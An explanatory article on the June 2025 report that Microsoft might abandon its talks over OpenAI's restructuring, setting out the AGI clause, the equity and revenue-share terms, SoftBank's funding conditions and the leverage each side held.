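# The June 2025 report that Microsoft might walk away from OpenAI's restructuring talks, and the deals that followed

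## What the Financial Times reported and why OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent

On 18 June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon talks about the terms of its partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Microsoft had been OpenAI's main corporate backer since 2019. A contract running to 2030 let it build OpenAI's models into its own products and tied much of OpenAI's business to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company with ordinary shares, but it needed Microsoft's consent. In June the two sides were still arguing over what Microsoft would get in return. They reached final terms in October 2025 and rewrote the contract again in April 2026.

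### The report of 18 June 2025

The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with Microsoft's plans. Varghese, summarizing the report for Reuters the same day, wrote that Microsoft had "considered halting" the talks if the two sides could not agree on critical issues such as the size of Microsoft's future stake in OpenAI. *Microsoft may halt OpenAI deal over restructuring disagreements* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, adds that Microsoft would then rely on its existing contract for access to OpenAI's technology until 2030, unless OpenAI offered equal or better terms. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

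Other details in the same report pointed towards a deal. According to heise online's *Microsoft wants to sit out the contract with OpenAI until 2030*, the newspaper's sources also said that the companies were talking almost daily and that Microsoft expected a positive outcome. Reuters' longer story quoted a joint statement in which the companies called themselves "optimistic we will continue to build together for years to come". That statement is weaker evidence because it was not a reply to the Financial Times. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Executives Discussed Accusing Microsoft of Anticompetitive Behavior* shows that the companies had given it to the Wall Street Journal for a different story two days earlier, on 16 June.

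The Financial Times described a contingency plan. A company can plan for talks to fail without having decided to leave them, and it may even want the other side to know that it can do without a deal. It is unknown whether anyone at Microsoft spoke to the newspaper for that reason. Some retellings left out the condition. Varghese and Babu's *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* kept the "if" for pausing the talks, but then stated without one that Microsoft "plans to rely on" its contract until 2030. The headline of heise's English article, which the site translated from German with technical assistance, presented the fallback as something Microsoft wanted, although the article itself describes a plan B.

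Microsoft stayed in the talks. It signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 11 September 2025, less than three months after the report, according to court records reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire.

If the talks failed, Microsoft would keep its existing rights for another five years, while OpenAI would remain stuck in a legal structure it was trying to leave.

### The nonprofit and its capped-profit arm

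OpenAI adopted that structure because it needed more money. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The founders expected donations to pay for the research, but by 2018 the board had concluded that donations would never cover the cost of computing power. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to the attorney general of California, the language model GPT-3, from 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years before.

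In March 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary beneath the nonprofit, at first a limited partnership and later a limited liability company. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees received claims on its future profits up to a cap, which OpenAI negotiated with each investor in advance. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the money they put in. Any profits above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

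The nonprofit's board also controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake at one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including all decisions about paying investors. Investors signed documents accepting that the mission came before their returns.

It is unclear how much the caps restrained anyone. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court records, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining". She expected the main financial return to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure. The problem for later investors was that a capped claim on profits is not a share of a company, which made it hard to compare with the stock they would normally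 buy.

### What Microsoft paid and what it received

Microsoft made three large investments in this subsidiary. It invested $1 billion in July 2019, with an option to invest another $1 billion. In March 2021 the companies agreed on up to $2 billion more, which became public only in January 2023, when Microsoft announced its third and largest investment. Quartz, reporting on testimony in May 2026, put the third investment at $10 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Said to Be Key Holdout for OpenAI Restructuring Plan* (2025) gave a total of $13.75 billion as of May 2025, slightly more than the sum of the three rounds.

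Many of these details became public through a lawsuit by Musk, which put internal emails and sworn testimony about the partnership on the record. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, accused the company and its leaders of betraying its nonprofit purpose and named Microsoft as a co-defendant. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the court dismissed his claims in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late.

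Microsoft (2025) listed the main terms of the contract in January 2025, and they still applied in mid-2025. Microsoft could use OpenAI's intellectual property, including its models, in products such as its AI assistant Copilot. OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, ran exclusively on Azure, and Microsoft also sold access to it. The companies shared revenue with each other. These terms were to last through 2030. Microsoft had recently given up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going to another supplier.

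According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial that the company's license to OpenAI's technology was "exclusive", although OpenAI kept the right to sell that technology itself. He listed three sources of income for Microsoft: payments for Azure, a profit share and the return on its equity investment. Microsoft had also obtained the right to place 20 of its full-time employees at OpenAI. Under the early agreements, Microsoft received no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, and OpenAI described the 2019 deal as licensing only "pre-AGI technologies".

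Microsoft did not get a seat on OpenAI's board. It had a nonvoting observer for less than a year and gave up that position in July 2024. OpenAI's lawyers relied on these facts in May 2025 when they told California's attorney general that Microsoft had never controlled the company. Their claim was about who ran OpenAI. Microsoft did have a separate right to block certain decisions.

### The restructuring OpenAI wanted

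OpenAI made its case for a new structure in December 2024. One stated aim was a nonprofit that could sustain itself (OpenAI, 2024). Unlike the plan OpenAI eventually carried out, the first version would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

OpenAI was under financial pressure to restructure. In their letter to California, its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change in the near term. The lawyers were arguing for the change and had reason to stress the need for it, but the court records also describe a financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank that depended on OpenAI completing the conversion.

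On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its restructuring plan. After discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, its board decided that the nonprofit would stay in control. The for-profit company would still become a public benefit corporation, or PBC. Delaware created this type of company in 2013, as Fortune (2025) explained, and a PBC must pursue profit and a social good that it defines when it incorporates. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests against that public benefit and the interests of people the company's conduct affects.

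For investors, the important change was that they would own stock with no cap on their profits. Altman wrote in a letter to employees, published with the announcement (OpenAI, 2025), that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate. With many strong competitors, he argued, OpenAI needed "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". The nonprofit would appoint the PBC's directors and hold a large block of its shares, though Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, declined to tell reporters how large.

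### Why Microsoft had to agree

On the day of the May announcement, Bloomberg reported, citing several unnamed people, that Microsoft was the biggest holdout among OpenAI's investors and wanted to be sure that the new structure protected its investment.

Microsoft could hold out because its first investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions." An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found in the court filings, lists these as changes to the company's structure, payments to the partners, and any merger or dissolution. Under the partnership agreement, a major decision needed a majority of investors' votes, weighted by the amount each had contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85 percent of the total, so the other investors could not approve anything it opposed.

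The 85 percent figure dates from 2019, before the later funding rounds, so by itself it does not prove that Microsoft still had a veto in 2025. The testimony of Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, is better evidence. He said under oath in the Musk case that the approval rights covered the conversion of OpenAI's for-profit arm into a PBC. Nadella, at the trial, more loosely described a right to participate in major decisions that affected Microsoft's ability to commercialize the technology. That description might have allowed OpenAI to argue that a purely corporate change did not need Microsoft's approval, but OpenAI does not appear to have argued this in public. In his letter of 5 May, Altman listed Microsoft, alongside the two attorneys general, among the parties with whom OpenAI still had to work out the details.

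For Microsoft to consent, the two companies also had to agree on how many shares in the new company Microsoft would receive for its existing claims on profits. Those claims were capped, while the new company would have ordinary shares with no cap. There is no standard formula for the conversion, which depends on how much the company is worth, how likely it is to reach the caps, and what the holder's other contract rights are worth. Microsoft and OpenAI had to negotiate the terms, which is why the size of Microsoft's future stake was central to the June report.

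### Why two attorneys general had to be satisfied

A larger stake for Microsoft meant a smaller one for everyone else, including the nonprofit, and two state officials were responsible for seeing that the nonprofit got a fair share. OpenAI had incorporated as a nonprofit in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law. The Delaware Department of Justice noted that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the planned conversion, and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the transaction. She wanted the safety mission to take priority over the public benefit corporation's financial interests, the nonprofit to keep control, and the exchange to treat the nonprofit fairly in both money and access to OpenAI's technology.

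California's authority comes from a different law, under which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, and the law also covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets there. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes this basis for his review. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring and to have the nonprofit's assets properly valued. OpenAI replied that the petitioners were objecting to a plan it had dropped, since the nonprofit would keep control.

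Deciding who would control OpenAI did not settle how much the nonprofit's stake was worth. *Microsoft Is Key Holdout for OpenAI Restructuring Plan* (2025), Advisor Perspectives' fuller text of Bloomberg's May story, reported that OpenAI still had to establish a fair market value for that stake and was asking California and Delaware for input. OpenAI therefore could not simply offer Microsoft a bigger stake in return for its consent, because it had to leave the nonprofit with a holding that both attorneys general would accept. California signed its agreement not to object on 27 October 2025. Delaware followed the next day, when OpenAI (2025) also announced Microsoft's support for the conversion.

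## How the AGI clause worked and why it was disputed

In the 2025 talks, the companies also disputed the AGI clause, the contract terms under which Microsoft could lose its rights to OpenAI's new technology if OpenAI reached AGI. By mid-2025, the clause combined a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board, a profit test called "sufficient AGI" and a restriction on Microsoft's own AGI work. The definition of AGI is public because the 2019 contract became a trial exhibit. Most of the other details come from news reports based on unnamed sources and documents that OpenAI gave to investors, and these reports conflict in places.

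### Why OpenAI wanted the clause

Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, described OpenAI's founding as a stand against the idea that giant corporations must control powerful new technology. OpenAI had promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but in July 2019 it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, one of the most valuable companies in the world. OpenAI used the AGI clause to reconcile the promise with the investment. Microsoft could sell what OpenAI built on the way to AGI, but AGI itself would stay with OpenAI. heise online, drawing on an October 2024 New York Times report, says the clause was meant to prevent Microsoft from misusing the technology.

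Microsoft does not seem to have fought hard over this. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (The Verge, 2026) quotes the definition of AGI in the 36-page 2019 contract. It is the definition from OpenAI's charter, changed from plural to singular. OpenAI wrote the charter in 2018 to state its mission, and the contract gave the same words a commercial effect.

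### The board's declaration

WIRED reported in 2025 that, under the clause as it then stood, OpenAI's board would decide whether a new model met the charter's definition of AGI, and Microsoft could object only by suing. This was the nonprofit's board, and its 2019 conflict rules would presumably have barred directors with a financial stake in OpenAI from voting on the question.

A valid declaration would have put at risk Microsoft's access to the new system and any that followed. Microsoft would have kept its license to the earlier models, so Copilot would have continued to work but fallen behind as OpenAI released better models to other customers. Microsoft's capped claim on OpenAI's profits was a separate right. *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a 2026 Reuters commentary, says OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, about 20 percent of its revenue, would essentially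 end with AGI, but it describes the contract after the changes of October 2025.

### Sufficient AGI and the $100 billion

The profit test reportedly dates from 2023. The Information, a technology news site, revealed it in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the passage quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" enough profit to pay Microsoft and the other early investors the full amount they could claim. The documents put that total at about $100 billion.

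According to WIRED, OpenAI had to produce evidence that the system could earn the money, but did not need to have earned it already. Microsoft had to agree that the evidence was good enough, though it could not unreasonably refuse. This gave Microsoft a say that it did not have over the board's declaration. If both tests applied, as WIRED described, Microsoft would have lost nothing from a declaration alone. It would have kept receiving new models until OpenAI had also shown sufficient AGI, and after that it would have had only the older ones.

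Some reports confused the ability to earn $100 billion in profit with earning it. heise online, for example, wrote that a model would count as AGI as soon as it "generates" that much profit. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Microsoft's contract ran to 2030. If OpenAI had to earn the $100 billion first, the clause could hardly have taken effect before the contract expired, whereas a test based on a forecast could have taken effect much sooner.

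The $100 billion figure was the sum at which early investors would reach their profit caps, not a measure of intelligence. The test therefore protected them from losing the technology before it was capable of paying them in full. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a cumulative $13 billion investment, according to trial testimony covered by GeekWire. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the $92 billion a target. Most of the $100 billion may have been Microsoft's share, but this is an inference from the two figures being similar and both dating from 2023.

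### The restriction on Microsoft's own AGI work

Press accounts agree that the contract also restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself, but they disagree about how far the restriction went. Some say Microsoft could not pursue AGI at all. Others say it could not use OpenAI's intellectual property to do so, which left it free to start from its own research.

Under the broad version, Microsoft depended completely on OpenAI. It could lose access to OpenAI's new models at AGI and could not build a replacement beforehand. Under the narrow version, Microsoft could prepare for that loss, but its engineers would have had to keep their work separate from models and code that they used every day. Ars Technica's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025) reported that the contract revised in October 2025 gave each company more freedom to pursue AGI independently.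 This is some evidence that the restriction had been a real constraint, but it does not show which version was correct. It is also unclear whether the restriction would have ended once OpenAI declared AGI, when it would have mattered most to Microsoft.

### An example: a declaration in 2026

Suppose the mid-2025 terms had stayed in force and OpenAI's board declared AGI in 2026. The model outperforms human professionals in tests covering most kinds of office work. It is new and expensive to run, and it has earned about $1 billion so far. OpenAI forecasts $100 billion in profit from it.

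The board compares the model with the charter definition and votes that it qualifies as AGI. Microsoft disagrees. It could argue that physical work is also economically valuable, or that passing a test is not the same as doing a job. OpenAI would answer that the definition does not require a system to be widely used. Microsoft cannot outvote the board, so it must either sue now or save its objections for the profit test.

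OpenAI then presents its forecast as evidence of sufficient AGI. Low earnings do not defeat the claim, since the test is what the system can generate. But the wording that The Information published gives no period for earning the profits, and the forecast depends heavily on that period. Reaching $100 billion would take $10 billion a year over ten years, or $25 billion a year over the four years from 2027 to 2030. heise online put OpenAI's expected loss for 2024 at around $5 billion. Microsoft could cite that loss to argue that no careful investor would accept the forecast. It could also ask whether OpenAI had subtracted the cost of training the model, and how much of the profit would have come from older products.

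If Microsoft refused to agree, and OpenAI called the refusal unreasonable and withheld the model, the dispute could go to court. The judge would have to decide whether Microsoft had reasonable grounds to doubt the forecast, a narrower question than whether the forecast was right. Microsoft might also ask the court to reopen the board's original declaration.

Someone would have had to decide whether Microsoft got the model while the case was pending, and that early order could have mattered more than the final judgment. Reuters' commentary mentions a reinsurer and a group of bondholders who spent five years in court over what their contract covered after a 2008 hurricane. A case that long, starting in 2026, would have ended in 2031, after Microsoft's rights had expired.

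### Whether Microsoft could really lose access

Reports differed on whether Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's technology. In December 2024, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI, according to The Decoder's summary. WIRED reported that OpenAI could withhold new models. The Information later moved closer to WIRED's account, writing that Microsoft had access through 2030 and that the "only risk" was a decision by OpenAI's board that it had reached AGI.

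The better evidence supports WIRED. When OpenAI announced the October 2025 agreement, it said that Microsoft's rights to models and products "now" included models developed after AGI. OpenAI would have had no reason to list those rights among the changes if Microsoft had already held them. The source may have been describing the practical effect of the 2023 terms, assuming that OpenAI could not show $100 billion in profits before 2030 and that Microsoft would therefore get everything until then.

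### The unreleased "Five Levels" paper

With so much depending on the definition, OpenAI's own research on how to measure progress became a problem for it. In July 2024 the company showed employees a scale with five levels, which The Decoder listed from a Bloomberg report:

1. Chatbots, which use natural language.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
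4. Innovators, which can make new inventions.
5. Systems that can do the work of an entire organization.

A source told Bloomberg that OpenAI was on the brink of the second level.

OpenAI also drafted but did not publish a paper titled "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". WIRED reported in June 2025 that the draft had caused a dispute inside the company. Unnamed sources told WIRED that specific statements about future capabilities could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. OpenAI responded that the five levels were an early attempt at terminology and that the document was not a scientific research paper.

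The contract makes the sources' concern understandable. If the board had declared AGI for a model that OpenAI's published scale placed at level three, Microsoft's lawyers would have cited the scale in court. OpenAI could have replied that the contract used the charter definition, which did not mention levels. A system might do most economically valuable work without being able to run an organization. Still, a company that wants to keep its options open has a reason not to publish such a scale, whatever the quality of the research. How much the contract contributed to the decision is unclear, and OpenAI's explanation could also be true.

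### Whether the clause was a useful safeguard

The clause limited commercial ownership on terms that investors had agreed to in advance. In 2023 the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined OpenAI's board paying investors their capped return, saying goodbye and going back to working for humanity. The investors would be unhappy but have no legal recourse. Without a term like this, Microsoft's license would have covered AGI like any other product, and the nonprofit would have had to buy back or renegotiate the rights when they were most valuable.

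The clause also required the two companies to define AGI in a contract, so OpenAI could not change what it meant by the term as freely as most other companies that say they are building AGI. The "Five Levels" dispute suggests that people inside OpenAI knew this.

However, the definition was poorly suited to a contract. Reuters' commentary, citing a 2023 paper by researchers at Google, calls it neither concrete nor easily observable. The definition leaves unclear which humans the system must outperform and whether anyone can measure this before the system is at work in the economy. The value of many jobs is also hard to establish. The commentary compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, through which insurers pass the risk of rare disasters to investors. After costly disputes, those bonds moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a given place. Buyers in biotech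 mergers similarly tie later payments to events such as US Food and Drug Administration approval of a drug.

Statements by the heads of the two companies imply very different readings of AGI. OpenAI's Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that the world had not changed much, which would mean the clause's condition had already been met. According to the same commentary, Microsoft's Nadella had dismissed AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" that year and proposed a different benchmark, 10 percent growth in the world economy, which was far from being met.

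OpenAI's board would have decided whether to declare AGI, and the company stood to gain from a declaration because it could then sell its best models without Microsoft offering the same ones. The rule against votes by directors with a financial stake addressed their personal interests but not the company's. Requiring Microsoft's agreement on sufficient AGI balanced this by giving the other interested party a say. Before the October 2025 agreement added an expert panel, no independent party would have reviewed the matter unless it reached a court.

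A more basic objection to the profit test is that expected profit was the wrong measure if the clause was meant to keep a dangerously powerful system out of commercial hands. A powerful system might have no prospect of earning $100 billion, perhaps because the nonprofit judged it too risky to sell widely. On WIRED's account, that system would have failed the test, and Microsoft would have kept its rights to it. The 2023 change, which made the clause safer for investors, therefore weakened it as a safeguard.

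### Who wanted to remove it

By the time of the June 2025 report, Microsoft was pressing to remove the clause. The Financial Times had reported in December 2024 that OpenAI itself was discussing removing it to attract more investment. The Decoder, summarizing The Information that month, said that both companies were considering the removal as part of OpenAI's change of structure.

OpenAI was therefore willing to give up the clause in return for the right concessions, even though it expressed the company's founding purpose more directly than any other term. By mid-2025 the clause had become one of OpenAI's bargaining tools. Microsoft wanted it removed because it had built products on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's board might now declare AGI before 2030. In 2019, people in the industry had regarded AGI as a fantasy.

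## Equity, revenue and what each side could threaten

Removing the AGI clause was part of a larger trade, in which Microsoft would exchange its capped claim on OpenAI's profits, and perhaps some of its revenue share, for ordinary shares. *Microsoft and OpenAI are haggling over the tech giant's stake* (Confino, 2024) reported that each company had hired investment banks to help work out how much equity Microsoft should get. Eight months later, the companies still had no agreement.

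### The size of the stake

The companies had discussed a Microsoft stake of between 20 and 49 percent, according to Financial Times figures repeated in Pakistan Today's *Microsoft considers ending talks with OpenAI over equity disagreement*. At OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion at the time, that range was worth $60 billion to $147 billion. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) cited a report by The Information that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to accept roughly 33 percent, or about $100 billion, in exchange for giving up its rights to future profits.

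The top of the range matched the share of profits that Microsoft was already due after recovering its investment. Fortune (2023), which had seen documents about the $10 billion investment, reported that once certain early partners had recovered their money, Microsoft would receive 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its own. At that rate, OpenAI would need about $17 billion in profit to pay back $13 billion. Microsoft's share would then fall to roughly 49 percent, according to the technology commentator M.G. Siegler.

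Siegler, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Risk Open War*, thought there was no way OpenAI would grant Microsoft 49 percent of its equity. Unlike Microsoft's right to a share of profits, the equity would not end when Microsoft reached its profit cap. He also argued that Microsoft should not want that much, because a larger stake would attract more attention from regulators. Semafor had reported in 2024 that Microsoft defended itself by saying it owned no part of OpenAI and only had a right to capped profits. Microsoft could not use that defense once it held shares.

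### What the $92 billion limited

The value of what Microsoft would give up depended partly on its profit cap, and published accounts conflict on what the cap covered. The Financial Times wrote that Microsoft received 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue up to $92 billion. If so, the payments would have stopped once OpenAI reached $460 billion in sales. Older documents and sworn testimony apply the $92 billion cap to Microsoft's investment instead.

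According to documents Fortune saw in January 2023, Microsoft could make at most $92 billion from its investment. Brad Smith's memo that month gave the same figure as the projected return. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that the formal term was a "target redemption amount", which would rise with inflation, and by another 20 percent a year from 2025, until Microsoft had received it. *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (The Decoder, 2023) had already mentioned a possible 20 percent annual increase, citing The Information.

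The Financial Times therefore probably combined two separate terms. A May 2026 report also suggests this. According to Fahrutdinov, The Information's sources said that a new $38 billion limit on revenue payments would save OpenAI about $97 billion by 2030. Without that limit, OpenAI must have expected to pay about $135 billion, more than a $92 billion limit would have allowed. This is weaker evidence than the memo because the companies had revised their contract in October 2025.

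The cap rose by 20 percent a year, which made it much looser than a fixed cap of $92 billion. One increase would bring it to about $110 billion and four to about $191 billion, before inflation. An investor who wants a 20 percent annual return loses little by waiting for a payment that grows by 20 percent a year, provided the payment eventually comes. Microsoft could therefore be patient about the cap. The larger risk was that OpenAI would never earn enough profit to reach it. When Musk's lawyer pressed Satya Nadella on the figure at the trial, he similarly replied that the return could also have been zero or negative.

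The nonprofit had more to lose from waiting, because it owned whatever remained after the investors reached their caps. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that the increases in the caps would reduce this remainder. He said that under the 2023 terms, OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay everyone's target amounts, including $92 billion for Microsoft and $6.08 billion for the nonprofit.

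The companies could not simply divide the shares in proportion to the target amounts. That would have given Microsoft about 33 percent, the stake OpenAI was reportedly offering, but the nonprofit would have received only about 2 percent and nothing for its claim to the remainder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were unlikely to accept that.

### Why revenue mattered more than equity

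One person who had discussed the talks with Microsoft executives told the Financial Times that the market cared about Microsoft's revenue, not how much of OpenAI it owned. The revenue share gave Microsoft 20% of OpenAI's sales, which it could report as income every quarter even while OpenAI was losing money. Shares in OpenAI would add nothing to Microsoft's sales and would be hard to sell before OpenAI went public.

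Suppose OpenAI's sales averaged $50 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. A 20 percent share of those sales would bring Microsoft $50 billion over the five years. At a $300 billion valuation, Microsoft would need almost 17 more percentage points of equity to make up for losing that income. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Threatens to Pull Plug on OpenAI Deal Over For-Profit Dispute* reports that OpenAI wanted to halve the share by 2030. If the lower rate applied for all five years, Microsoft would lose $25 billion, equal to about 8 points of equity.

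The comparison leaves out some advantages of equity. Microsoft would still own the shares after 2030, and their value had no upper limit. But Microsoft would be trading income it already received for an asset whose price depended on OpenAI's future. That income was also growing. Microsoft's commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, brought in $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to the company's annual filing as reported in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026).

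### What OpenAI risked if the talks failed

Investors had been attaching conditions about OpenAI's structure to their money since at least 2024. That year, Reuters reported that a $6.5 billion funding round depended on a change in structure (quoted in MacDailyNews' *OpenAI’s huge valuation contingent on upending corporate structure*, 2024). According to the Financial Times, investors in OpenAI's last two rounds had agreed that their equity would become debt if the conversion failed. OpenAI would then owe them money while it was making losses.

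SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an investment of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. SoftBank would pay $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not recapitalized by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances. The recapitalization had to change OpenAI's "economic waterfall", the order in which it paid out profits, so OpenAI could not meet the condition without settling Microsoft's claim.

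The Financial Times put the possible cut at $10 billion out of $30 billion. The figures differ because SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion of the $40 billion on to other investors, leaving about $30 billion as its own commitment. OpenAI's shortfall could have reached $20 billion if those investors had stayed away too.

A failed conversion would also have blocked the stock market listing that OpenAI wanted. But people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times they expected investors to keep their commitments even if the deal came late. That is plausible for SoftBank, which called OpenAI its most important partner and would have hurt its own investment by withholding money. However, it could also have asked for better terms in return for more time.

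### What Microsoft would keep and what it risked

Without a deal, Microsoft would keep its existing rights until 2030, along with its veto over the restructuring. The main legal danger was the AGI clause.

Microsoft's license covered OpenAI's technology, but the practical danger was that its engineers would have to spend five years getting that technology from a company that might be reluctant to help them. Access had caused trouble before. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, a 2024 DeepLearning.AI article, mentions reports that Microsoft engineers had downloaded critical OpenAI software without following the agreed procedures.

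Microsoft also needed OpenAI to stay solvent. Michael Wetter testified that Microsoft would have spent more than $100 billion on the partnership by June 2026, including its investments and the cost of building and running data centers, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft spent over $100 billion on OpenAI partnership*. Wetter said that many of the costs came before any revenue. If OpenAI had lost its funding, Microsoft could have been left with computing capacity built for a customer that could no longer pay for it.

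GeekWire reported Nadella's testimony that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI". By mid-2025 Microsoft was trying to reduce that dependency. Axios noted that the company had brought in Mustafa Suleyman and Jay Parikh to build up its own AI work and had started offering Grok, a model from Musk's xAI, to Azure customers. Nadella expected the best models to become interchangeable, with more of the value in the applications built on them. If he was right, losing OpenAI's newest models would matter less each year.

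### Computing power and Windsurf

The companies were also arguing about computing power. Altman and OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had said that OpenAI did not have enough to run ChatGPT, train new models and release products. Two former Microsoft executives told the Financial Times that Altman's demands for more infrastructure, delivered faster, had badly strained the relationship. Each request required Microsoft to spend more in advance and take scarce machines away from its own AI teams.

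OpenAI had gradually found other suppliers of computing power. Microsoft made an exception in June 2024 to let OpenAI use Oracle's cloud, and OpenAI later joined Oracle and SoftBank in the Stargate data center project. ITPro's *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior* mentions a $12 billion contract with CoreWeave, another cloud provider, and Axios mentions a deal to use Google's cloud. These agreements made OpenAI less dependent on Azure, but Microsoft still had a right of first refusal on new capacity.

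Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed over the intellectual property of Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI planned to buy for $3 billion. Axios reported that the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's technology, including anything OpenAI acquired. Microsoft owns GitHub, whose coding assistant competed with Windsurf, so OpenAI would have been buying technology that a direct competitor could use. OpenAI wanted an exception, but Microsoft had to agree to it. The purchase fell through in July 2025.

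Windsurf was small compared with a stake worth $100 billion, but it mattered because the same problem would arise with every company OpenAI bought while the contract lasted.

### The antitrust option

OpenAI also had a possible threat. The Wall Street Journal reported on 16 June that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, which they saw as a "nuclear option", according to people familiar with the matter. This could include asking federal regulators to review the contract and running a public campaign. The complaint would probably have argued that Microsoft was using its position in cloud computing and its contract rights to suppress competition, according to the Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Weighs 'Nuclear Option' of Antitrust Complaint Against Microsoft*.

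Microsoft had some reason to worry about an antitrust complaint from OpenAI. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad antitrust investigation into Microsoft in 2024 and had also examined its investment in OpenAI. A complaint would have given the regulators a witness with inside knowledge of the contract. OpenAI had already made a milder antitrust argument over Windsurf, suggesting that both companies could avoid regulatory trouble if Microsoft did not receive the startup's technology.

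However, filing an antitrust complaint had serious weaknesses as a way to win the 2025 talks, so the threat was more useful to OpenAI than a filing would have been. A review could easily have lasted beyond SoftBank's deadline, and OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's signature in the meantime. Axios warned that the move could backfire by bringing closer government oversight of OpenAI itself. OpenAI would also have been attacking a contract it had signed and renegotiated several times, while asking two attorneys general to approve a deal that made Microsoft a major shareholder.

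### How credible the walk-away was

Siegler read the Financial Times story as Microsoft's answer to the antitrust threat. The timing fits that reading but does not prove that Microsoft planned the story.

People close to the two companies described Microsoft's position differently, each in a way that helped their own side. One person close to Microsoft told the Financial Times that the company was "happy with the current contract" and prepared to let it run until 2030. Another said that Microsoft knew the restructuring was OpenAI's problem to solve. A person close to OpenAI said that Microsoft was "just making OpenAI sweat" and needed OpenAI's technology to compete with Google and Meta.

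Microsoft's need for OpenAI's technology gave OpenAI limited leverage, because Microsoft would keep its access without a new deal unless OpenAI could use the AGI clause. OpenAI faced a deadline in December 2025, while Microsoft's contract had more than four years left. Microsoft could therefore credibly threaten to wait for a better offer.

A threat to stay out until 2030 was less credible. Microsoft would have had to accept the risk of an AGI declaration, endanger its largest AI customer's funding and then negotiate again as its rights expired. Axios' sources close to both companies were quite hopeful about reaching a workable deal, which suggests that neither side expected Microsoft to go that far.

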